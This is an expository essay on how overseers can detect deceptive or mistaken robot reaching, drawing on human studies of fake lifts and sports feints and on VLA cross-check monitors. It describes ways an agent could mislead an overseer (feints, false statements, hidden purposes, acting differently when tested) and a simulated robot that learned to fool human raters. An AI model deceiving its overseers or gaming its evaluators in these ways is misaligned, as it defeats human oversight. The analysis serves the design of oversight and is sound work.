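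In the next experiment, actors lifted objects of 6.5, 11.5 and 19 kg, and then lifted a 4 kg object as if it had each of those weights. Viewers judged whether each lift was fake. When they thought it was, they estimated both the object's real weight and the weight the actor was pretending to lift. They caught more of the fakes when the pretended weight was greater. Their estimates of the pretended weight rose as it increased, while their estimates of the real weight were too high but stayed about the same. So they could see both that the actor was pretending and, roughly, how heavy the object really was.

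Viewers do much worse with smaller movements. Finisguerra, Amoruso and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated Representations of Deceptive Intentions and Kinematic Adaptations*, filmed a hand lifting one of two cubes that looked the same but weighed 100 g and 550 g. Their experiment also separates deception from error, because it included three kinds of lift:

- In a *truthful* lift, the actor knew the weight and lifted the cube normally.
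- In a *deceptive* lift, the actor knew the weight but pretended the cube was the other one.
- In a *mistaken* lift, the experimenter had told the actor the wrong weight, so the actor had to adjust once the cube left the table.

Sixteen viewers then judged whether each cube was light or heavy. The researchers used a score called *d′* to measure how well the viewers could tell the weights apart. A viewer who is guessing has a *d′* of 0. The last column converts *d′* into the share of answers that a viewer with no bias towards "light" or "heavy" would get right.

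| Lift | *d′* | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.47 | 59% |
| Mistaken | 0.56 | 61% |
| Deceptive | −0.20 | 46% |

Viewers' scores for deceptive lifts were not reliably different from guessing. The actors' deceit therefore hid the weight, but their honest mistakes didn't.

Deceptive actors bent their wrist while still reaching, whereas actors who had expected a heavy cube and got a light one bent their index finger more as they lifted it. But both deceptive and mistaken actors took longer than truthful ones to lift the heavy cube, so an overseer who noticed only a slow lift could not tell deception from a mistake.

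Finisguerra and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the viewers' motor cortex as they watched, and measured how strongly a hand muscle and a forearm muscle responded. Deceptive lifts increased the response in both muscles. Mistaken lifts reduced it, but only in the hand muscle, which adjusts the grip. The researchers conclude that the motor system responds separately to an actor's intention and to the details of the movement. The motor system might instead have responded to the bent wrist, which appeared only in the deceptive lifts. The researchers argue against this because the forearm muscle extends the wrist rather than bending it. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on two muscles in 16 people.

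Interfering with the brain gives stronger evidence. In *Action simulation plays a critical role in deceptive action recognition*, Tidoni, Borgomaneri and colleagues (2013) asked viewers to judge whether an actor was faking the weight of a cube. Viewers got worse at this after magnetic pulses disrupted the left inferior frontal cortex, which is active both when people act and when they watch others act. Disrupting the left temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people reason about what others believe, made no difference.

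Disrupting the frontal area also had no effect on a second task, in which viewers watched the same films and judged whether a dot lay on the hand's path. Tidoni explains in a doctoral thesis that this task requires a general memory of the path, but not attention to small changes in acceleration or posture. A person can therefore know where the hand went and still miss the fake. An overseer that stores the hand's position only a few times a second might miss these small changes too.

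These experiments can't show how often people see through fakes in everyday life, because the researchers picked the clips to suit the task. Tidoni and colleagues started with 72 clips and kept 26 that people had judged correctly about 75% of the time.

Observers may detect an actor's error partly by noticing that the action doesn't go as they predicted. In *Inferring false beliefs from the actions of oneself and others*, Grèzes, Frith and Passingham (2004) suggest that this is why several brain areas became active when people judged that an action reflected a false belief.

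### Feints

Athletes practise both deceiving opponents and spotting deception. Sebanz and Shiffrar (2009) asked basketball players and novices whether a player was about to pass the ball or was faking. The two groups did about equally well with still pictures, but the basketball players did better when they could see the movement, even when it was shown only as points of light. Experience seems to have taught them to read motion rather than posture.

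*Detecting Deception in Movement* (Brault, Bideau and colleagues, 2012) examines which parts of a movement give the deceiver away. In a rugby side-step, an attacker appears to head to one side of a defender, then runs past on the other. Attackers exaggerate how far out they plant their outer foot and how far they turn their head and upper body, none of which commits them to a direction. They keep the sideways movement of their centre of mass small, because otherwise they could not change direction in time. The researchers call the exaggerated movements deceptive signals and the movement of the centre of mass an honest signal.

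Researchers recorded real attackers, picked eight side-steps that had each sent a real defender at least 5 cm the wrong way, and added four runs without a feint. Fourteen professional rugby players and 14 novices then faced a virtual attacker through a headset. The scene went blank either when the attacker's foot landed before his first change of direction or 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after it landed, and the participants said which way he would go.

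At 100 milliseconds, the professionals judged about 82% of the side-steps correctly and the novices about 24%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the feint had convinced most of the novices. When the attacker ran without a feint, both groups had reached about 97% accuracy by then.

To find out which signals each group followed, Brault and colleagues calculated how soon each part of the attacker's body would reach its turning point at its present speed:

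*τ = distance or angle remaining ÷ speed at which it is closing*

If the centre of mass has 30 cm to go and is moving sideways at 60 cm per second, τ is half a second. The professionals' accuracy followed τ for the centre of mass most closely, while the novices' followed τ for the turn of the upper body. These are correlations, so the players may have been using other signals that change at the same time.

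In a second experiment, 12 professionals and 12 novices could move to tackle the attacker.

| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time before moving | 268 ms | 193 ms |
| Side-steps on which they first went the wrong way | 14% | 42% |
| Final distance from the attacker | 49 cm | 71 cm |

The professionals waited about 75 milliseconds longer and still ended up closer to the attacker.

Experience can also make people easier to fool. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes a study in which boxers watched films and moved a joystick to dodge a punch or exploit an opening, but were supposed to leave it still when they saw a feint. Experts responded to 47% of the feints, intermediate boxers to 30% and beginners to 23%. One plausible reason is that a boxer who ignores a real punch gets hit, so reacting early is worth some false alarms. Reacting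 early is riskier for a rugby defender, who lets the attacker through by moving too soon. An overseer who can pause a robot with little disruption is in a position more like the boxer's.

Spotting a fake differs from knowing what will happen next, as *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves* points out. An overseer may only need to recognise that a reach is deceptive to stop the arm, but warning the person whose hand is in the way also requires knowing where the arm is really going.

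### Three ways to mislead someone about a mug

Suppose the mug is on the left again and the bottle on the right. The overseer wants the agent to take the mug and make tea.

| Case | What the agent says | Where the hand sets off | What it takes | What exposes the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, true reach | "I'm taking the mug" | right | bottle | the reach target |
| Misleading start, late correction | nothing | left | bottle | the true object goal, or the reach target after the turn |
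| Hidden purpose | "I'm taking the mug to make tea" | left | mug | neither |

The false statement is the easiest to catch. Anyone who can see the table will notice the hand going towards the bottle, and an overseer who can inspect the planned movements may notice before the arm moves. But the mismatch alone doesn't show that the agent lied, because stated reasoning can be unfaithful without intent to mislead. A probe for the object goal could give an earlier warning, but only if it recovers the object the agent has chosen and not just the word "mug".

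When an agent starts a reach misleadingly, the reach target is unreliable early in the movement. Bayes' rule shows how much the possibility of a feint should weaken the observer's confidence. Suppose the mug and the bottle are equally likely goals, and an honest agent starts to the left in 90% of its reaches for the mug and 5% of its reaches for the bottle. An observer who sees the hand go left should be about 95% sure that the agent is reaching for the mug. If the agent feints left in a fifth of its reaches for the bottle, 24% of those reaches will start to the left, and the observer should be only 79% sure. If it always feints, the observer should be 47% sure, which is close to the 50% it assumed before the hand moved.

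The observer can then wait, as the rugby professionals did, or find out the object goal another way. The planned movements help only if they include the turn. π0.5 plans only ten actions at a time, so a later turn would not yet show. If the agent also says it is taking the mug, its words and its movement will both mislead the observer until the hand turns.

In the hidden-purpose case, the agent does take the mug, but to keep somebody else from using it. The object goal and the reach target are both what they seem. The same problem arose with the surgeon's scalpel, but here the agent also has a reason to make the two purposes look alike.

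People can deceive with true statements too. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, scanned people as they sent an opponent in a game either honest messages or deceptive ones, some of which were true. Checking those true messages against the facts would not have revealed the deceit, which was in the sender's intention. Several brain areas, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides, were more active when people sent deceptive messages, whether true or false, than when they sent honest ones. These are average differences, so they don't provide a way to catch a particular lie.

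An overseer needs evidence beyond the reaching movement to expose a hidden purpose. What the agent does with the mug afterwards may reveal that purpose, though perhaps too late. The purpose may also show if the agent leaves the mug alone when nobody else wants it, or when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

### Is movement harder to fake than words?

An agent can say "mug" as easily as "bottle", but a feint uses up time and distance and can throw a runner off balance. This seems a good reason to trust movement over words. The rugby results support this, since attackers could turn their heads freely but had to control their centre of mass.

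Richardson and Johnston (2005), in *Person Recognition from Dynamic Events*, give a more general reason. Many things shape a movement at once, including the person's build, strength and intention, and changing one can't cancel out the effect of another. Someone who fakes a limp may therefore get some details right but not all.

In one study, young men walked across a room normally and then as if they were 70 years old, with only points of light visible. Fifty viewers saw one normal and one disguised walk at a time and judged whether the same man had done both. They were right 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the disguises only partly worked. The men who fooled viewers best had changed how they shifted their weight, which suggests that a deceiver can learn to alter the signal that would give him away.

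For a hand on a table, the cost in distance is easy to calculate. Suppose the hand moves in a straight line towards the wrong object for a distance *a*, then turns and goes straight to the right one, which was originally a distance *d* away. If *θ* is the angle between the two directions at the start, then:

*extra distance = a + √(d² + a² − 2ad cos θ) − d*

For a false start of 10 cm and an object 20 cm away, this gives:

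| Angle between the objects | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| 180° (opposite sides) | 20 cm |
| 90° | 12.4 cm |
| 30° | 2.4 cm |
| 0° (same direction) | 0 cm |

A feint doubles the length of the reach when the mug and the bottle are on opposite sides. When they are 30 degrees apart, it adds only 12%, which an observer could easily mistake for an ordinary wobble. If the bottle stands behind the mug, the agent doesn't have to feint, because it can head straight for the bottle and seem to be going for the mug most of the way. The argument that deception requires extra movement therefore fails when both objects lie in the same direction. An honest agent would make the same movement, so the lack of a detour isn't evidence of honesty.

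The other drawbacks of deceptive movement also depend on the agent. A rugby player has a fraction of a second to get past a defender, but a robot clearing a table may have plenty of time, and an arm bolted to the table can't lose its balance. An agent can hide its purpose without any extra movement. The only thing it can't fake is the end of its reach, because its hand has to arrive at the object it takes. The end of the reach is therefore reliable evidence of which object the agent took, but it leaves the overseer little or no time to act.

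### Deception by robots

Designers can make a robot move in ways that mislead observers. There is very little evidence that robots come to deceive people without anyone intending it, and a robot that carries out its designer's deception does not add to that evidence.

The best-known example is a simulated robot that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. People trained it to grasp an object by watching short videos of its attempts and choosing the better ones. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

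This counts as deception under the definition above, because training favoured the behaviour for the false belief it gave observers. But the robot probably had no notion of an observer, and it would have done the same in an empty room. To see that the behaviour depended on an observer, one would have to change what people could see during training, which the researchers in effect did. People had judged the hand's position from a single camera, where it looked right. Checking its position in three dimensions would have exposed the deception at once.

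The experiments in which VLAs reached for the wrong object have not shown comparable deception. Jiang, Zhang, Fang, Grant and their colleagues did not test whether the robots behaved differently when watched, so their results can't rule it out. But these robots learned mainly by copying demonstrations, which gives them no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and their reliance on familiar scenes and remembered places already explains most of their mistakes.

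## What does checking the two levels against each other add?

An overseer that compares the object goal with the reach target can catch a robot that names one object and goes for another. In simulation, a check of this kind has also helped a robot succeed more often, because the robot could discard bad movements before making them. But the check can't detect a wrong goal that appears in both readings, and if mismatches are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

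### A cross-check, step by step

Suppose the mug is on the left, the bottle is on the right, and someone has asked for the mug. A cross-check then has four steps:

1. Get the object goal from the instruction, the robot's written plan or a probe.
2. Infer an object from the movement. The overseer can calculate where the planned movements will take the hand, predict their outcome in a simulator, or watch the hand itself. It then works out which object is there.
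3. Compare the two objects.
4. Continue if they match, stop if they clearly differ, and ask a person if the evidence is unclear.

The second step identifies the object at the place the movement leads to, because "the mug" can't be compared with "20 cm left" without knowing where the objects are on the table. If the movement could lead to several objects, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each.

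If the object goal came from the instruction, a mismatch means the robot isn't doing what the person asked, whatever the reason. If it came from the robot's plan, a mismatch means the plan is a poor guide to the movement, even if the movement is right. A probe that recovers only the word "mug" gives no information beyond the instruction. The simplest check uses only the instruction and a view of the table, and it would be enough to catch π0.5 taking the ketchup when asked for the milk.

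### Checking movements against a written plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a check that compares a robot's proposed movements with its plan before the robot acts. In one example, the robot planned to pick up the alphabet soup but grasped the cream cheese.

They started with π0 and trained it to alternate between writing and moving. To make the training examples, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro watch videos of demonstrations, divide them into subtasks and describe each one in a sentence. They then checked the descriptions by hand. The trained robot writes out its whole plan, what it has already done and what it needs to do next. Each time it writes a new subtask, the check runs as follows:

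1. The robot proposes ten sequences of movements for the subtask, which differ because chance plays a part in generating them.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences, each until the robot is ready to write again.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the subtask, an image from the start of the task and two images of the simulated result. It judges whether the result fulfils the subtask.
4. The robot uses the first sequence that passes.

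Wu and colleagues tested the method on ten long LIBERO tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, and on altered versions of them. They also created 13 tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. For example, a robot that had learned to put the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket might have to put in the soup and the butter. The table gives the average success rates over 50 runs of each task for a robot trained on their largest dataset.

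| Test | Plan without the check | Plan with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills | 38% | 53% |

The gains varied a lot between tasks. When the robot had to fetch the cream cheese and the tomato sauce, the check raised its success rate from 30% to 82%. When it had to fetch the milk and the tomato sauce, the rate rose only from 2% to 4%. The check can't help if none of the ten sequences would work. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time, but if the robot never reaches for the milk, generating more sequences doesn't help. A robot trained on the smallest dataset gained nothing on new combinations, succeeding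 in 18% of runs without the check and 16% with it.

Computing time averaged 147 milliseconds per step with one candidate sequence and 347 milliseconds with ten. These averages are low because one judgment covers a whole subtask, which takes many steps. Each query to GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds, and the robot has to wait for at least one favourable answer before starting the subtask.

GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when objects hid one another. A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and predicted outcomes with copies of the same simulator, so the predictions were about as good as they could be. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and any errors in either would carry over into the check.

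Wu and colleagues describe their method as making the robot's reasoning faithful. It doesn't do so in the stricter sense used by Foutter and colleagues, because a movement can fit a plan that played no part in producing it. But the check can still let the plan control which object the robot takes, even if the network ignored the plan when it generated the sequences. If the plan named the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o should reject the sequences that took the soup, and the robot would take the butter as long as at least one sequence went for it.

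### Four combinations

The two readings can match and still be wrong. For example, both may indicate the bottle when the overseer wanted the mug. The overseer therefore has to compare each reading with the goals it would accept, as well as with the other reading.

| Object goal | Reach target | What the overseer should conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (the mug) | Acceptable (the mug's place) | Neither reading shows a problem, though both could be wrong | Continue and keep checking |
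| Acceptable (the mug) | Unacceptable (the bottle's place) | The robot may be following a habit or a remembered place, its plan may be false, or the overseer may have misread the movement | Stop before the hand arrives |
| Unacceptable (the bottle) | Acceptable (the mug's place) | The plan or probe may be wrong, the hand may turn later, or the robot may be reaching for the right place by accident | Pause and ask |
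| Unacceptable (the bottle) | Unacceptable (the bottle's place) | The robot is probably pursuing the wrong goal competently | Stop and correct the goal |

The third case matters even though the hand is going to the right place. Suppose the robot is trying to get the bottle and reaches for where the bottle used to stand. If the mug is there now, the robot will take the mug, and the overseer will have learned nothing about what it will do tomorrow.

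The second and fourth cases need different remedies. A robot with the right goal and a bad movement may only need to try another movement, as in *Do What You Say*, but that won't help a robot that is trying to get the bottle.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a check that lets the robot ask questions. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot again proposes ten movement sequences. A learned model predicts their outcomes, one Gemini model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares the descriptions with the person's instruction. The second Gemini model can also answer "none of the above". The researchers use examples with known answers to adjust how readily the system rules options out, so that the options it keeps should include the right ones at least 85% of the time. If only one movement sequence remains, the robot carries it out. If several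 options remain, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements.

A real robot arm used this system to put a cup in one of two bins. An earlier version that never asked questions raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear, but by 15 when they were ambiguous. Asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

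People had to correct the arm's movements about 6% of the time with this system, compared with 16% for a method that asked for help whenever several copies of the robot's policy disagreed about how to move. Yuan and colleagues point out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so disagreement about the movement needn't mean uncertainty about the task. This is a reason for a cross-check to compare objects with objects rather than treat every unusual hand path as a mismatch.

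### When both readings are wrong

A robot may misunderstand a request, write the wrong plan and then follow it. *Do What You Say* can miss this error because it checks the robot's movements against the plan. If someone asks for the soup and the robot writes "pick up the butter", its checker, GPT-4o, would presumably reject a movement that happens to take the soup. This seems to have mattered little in the experiments, since the plans were usually right and most failures came from the movements. Also comparing the plan with the instruction would catch such a misunderstanding, but not a case where the person asked for the wrong object.

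The readings can also share a source of error. Suppose a reflection makes the bottle look like a mug in the camera image. If the robot's plan, its movement and the overseer's prediction all rely on that camera, they will agree on the mug while the hand closes on the bottle. The system by Yuan and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its second Gemini model relies only on the first one's report, which might wrongly place the cup in the clean bin. The 85% guarantee assumes accurate descriptions, so it doesn't cover such mistakes. An overseer gains more from a second reading that could fail for different reasons, such as one from another camera or from a sensor that weighs the object in the gripper.

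Comparing the two levels won't reveal a hidden purpose, because both readings are still correct. A robot that takes the mug to keep it from someone else has the expected object goal and reach target.

### Missed goals and crooked movements

A check can also react to errors that don't matter, such as a hand that drifts off course and then corrects itself. The human brain may treat such errors differently from failures. Krigolson and Holroyd, in *Predictive information and error processing*, propose that one system in the middle of the frontal lobes detects when a person has missed a goal, while another in the posterior parietal cortex handles movement errors that the person can still correct. *Multiple errors, multiple systems* adds the cerebellum to the second system and gives the example of someone reaching for a cup of coffee.

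The main evidence comes from the *error-related negativity*, a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that appears when people make a mistake. *Hierarchical Error Processing During Motor Control* (Krigolson, 2007) describes two experiments that measured it, each with 15 people.

In the first, people used a joystick to keep a cursor between two moving barriers. Occasionally the barriers moved so fast that a collision was unavoidable. In matched trials, the barriers moved just as fast, but the computer moved the cursor with them, so there was no collision. The frontal signal was stronger after collisions, so it wasn't just a reaction to the sudden movement. It peaked 73 milliseconds after contact, and a signal towards the back of the head followed 82 milliseconds later.

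The second experiment separated the two kinds of error more clearly. People steered a cursor towards a target, and in two thirds of the trials the target jumped as soon as they began. In half of those trials, the cursor failed to respond when they tried to correct its path. The jump made the planned movement wrong but left the goal within reach. It produced signals towards the back of the head but no frontal error signal. The frontal signal appeared about 250 milliseconds after people tried a correction that didn't work.

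The frontal system can also use warnings. In a later version of the barrier task, Krigolson and Holroyd showed a coloured square half a second before some of the fast movements. People had to learn for themselves which colour predicted a collision. The frontal signal began 192 milliseconds before contact with a warning and 12 milliseconds before contact without one.

The evidence is better for the frontal half of the proposal than for the other half. *Using brain potentials to understand prism adaptation* reports a similar frontal signal when people wearing prisms, which shift what they see, reached for a target and missed. But *Neural correlates of error prediction in a complex motor task* describes the findings on errors in the movement itself as "not that clear". In a further experiment, Krigolson found that one of the two signals that followed the target's jump came too late to guide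 the correction, and the other did not appear. Scalp electrodes also give only a rough idea of where in the brain a signal comes from.

*Visuomotor Prediction Errors Modulate EEG Activity Over Parietal Cortex* (Savoie, Thénault and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct support to the parietal half of the proposal. In the experiment, 15 men steered a cursor that moved at a 45-degree angle to their hand. In some trials they had only been told where to aim, and in others they had adapted through practice. The researchers analysed only trials in which the cursor hit the target, so the main difference was how far the cursor's path departed from what the brain predicted. This difference changed activity over the parietal cortex, as the proposal implies. But the paper also cites earlier studies that found a frontal error signal when a force pushed the hand off course or the cursor moved at an angle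 to the hand. People often miss the target when they first meet such a disturbance, so that signal may still have reflected a missed goal.

*EEG Theta Dynamics within Frontal and Parietal Cortices for Error Processing* suggests that the two kinds of error may differ in size rather than in kind. When people reached with prisms, frontal activity rose with the size of the error when errors were large, but not when they were small. The researchers suggest that the brain corrects small errors automatically and involves the frontal areas only once an error passes some threshold.

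In the experiments by Krigolson and Holroyd, people had the right goal and failed to achieve it, so the results don't show that the brain compares an object goal with a reach target. They do suggest that an overseer should leave small deviations to the robot's own controller and raise an alarm only when the robot seems unlikely to reach an acceptable object.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if mismatches are rare. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 reaches, and the object goal and the reach target don't match in 100 of them. A check that catches 95% of the mismatches and wrongly flags 2% of the other reaches would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

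| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No mismatch | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about one in 22. The check classifies about 98% of all reaches correctly, but that figure means little here, because a check that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% correctly.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much disruption the alarms cause and what they prevent. If each false alarm delays the robot by ten seconds, the delays total about five and a half hours over the 100,000 reaches. That may be too much to prevent 95 cases of taking the ketchup instead of the milk, but well worth it if the robot might otherwise pick up a knife.

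A second check on the flagged reaches would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave about 130 alarms, 90 of them real, but missed mismatches would rise from 5 to about 10. If both checks relied on the same misleading camera image, the second would mostly repeat the first one's false alarms.

Mismatches are much more common when current robots face new instructions in familiar scenes. If half of the 100,000 reaches were mismatches, the same check would raise 48,500 alarms, and 47,500 of them would be real. An alarm during a test with unusual requests is therefore much better evidence of a problem than one during routine work.

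The same caution applies to published accuracy figures. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a chunk of movements is likely to lead to failure, without identifying which object the robot is after. On test data from LIBERO, it classified 95.4% of the chunks correctly and let through 2% of the bad ones. An overseer can't tell from these figures how many alarms would be real in a kitchen where bad chunks were much rarer. Rarity also makes such a network harder to train, because the many safe examples can outweigh the few dangerous ones. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the examples that were harder to classify.

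### Early readings and late ones

A check also has to finish in time. Sun and colleagues' check takes about 184 milliseconds, which would fit into the half second between π0.5's chunks. A GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, so it fits only between subtasks. If someone moves the mug after GPT-4o has approved the movements, the approval is out of date. An overseer that uses a slow check on the plan therefore still needs a fast check on the hand's movements.

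Evidence usually gets better as the reach goes on, while the time left to act on it shrinks. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors that look for any kind of failure, each set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Two of them, both trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, show the trade-off:

| Share of failures caught by this point in the run | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
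|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM, which keeps track of earlier activity | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |

SAFE-MLP caught slightly more failures by the end of a run, but SAFE-LSTM caught far more by the halfway point. SAFE-LSTM would be the better choice for an overseer that can prevent harm halfway through but not at the end. Neither could be expected to catch every failure early, since some happen only near the end of a run.

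An overseer can respond in stages. It can slow the arm when the first planned movements point towards the wrong object, then stop it if the next chunk does too. Slowing the arm gives the overseer more time to look and does little harm if the alarm is false. How long it can wait before stopping the arm depends on what the hand might touch. For example, it can safely let the hand get closer to a wrong cup than to a hot pan.

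### Testing whether the readings follow

If the object goal and the reach target have agreed in a thousand ordinary reaches, they may have agreed only because nothing changed. A more informative test is to replace the instruction or swap an object and see whether both readings and the robot's action change to match.

If the overseer asks for the bottle rather than the mug, the object goal, the reach target and the hand should all switch to the bottle. If the mug and bottle trade places instead, the reach target and the hand should follow the mug while the object goal stays the same.

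How a robot fails these tests shows what is wrong. If both readings follow the change but the hand doesn't, the readings come from something that doesn't control the arm. If the hand follows but one reading doesn't, the robot is working properly and the overseer needs a better monitor. If nothing follows, all three may depend on the familiar scene, and their perfect agreement in ordinary use was worthless as evidence.

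If "the mug" and "the white cup" refer to the same object, a robot's hand should go to the same place for either wording. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a system that rewords an instruction in several ways, scores every pairing of a wording with a candidate movement, and carries out the best one. This may help a robot that responds better to some wordings than to others. But if a robot takes different objects when only the wording changes, an overseer learns that the object goal does not reliably control it.

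The overseer's own tools need checking too. A model meant to predict the outcome of a movement might ignore the movement and predict whatever usually happens in that scene, so it would approve a bad reach as readily as a good one. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers kept the scene the same but gave their model movements from another sequence for the same task, reversed movements or no movement, then compared its predictions with what had really happened. If the predictions were just as accurate with these wrong inputs as with the correct movements, the model could not have been using the movements.

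Wu and colleagues varied both instructions and scenes, but they mainly measured whether the robot succeeded. To test the check itself, they would also have to record whether the plan, GPT-4o's judgment and the movement each changed as it should. Rewriting the plan to name another object would be an especially direct test, because GPT-4o should then reject movements it had previously accepted.

An overseer can't swap the mug and the bottle during a real reach, so it has to run such tests beforehand and assume the robot will behave the same way in use. That assumption is weaker if the robot has been retrained since the tests, or if it can tell when someone is testing it.
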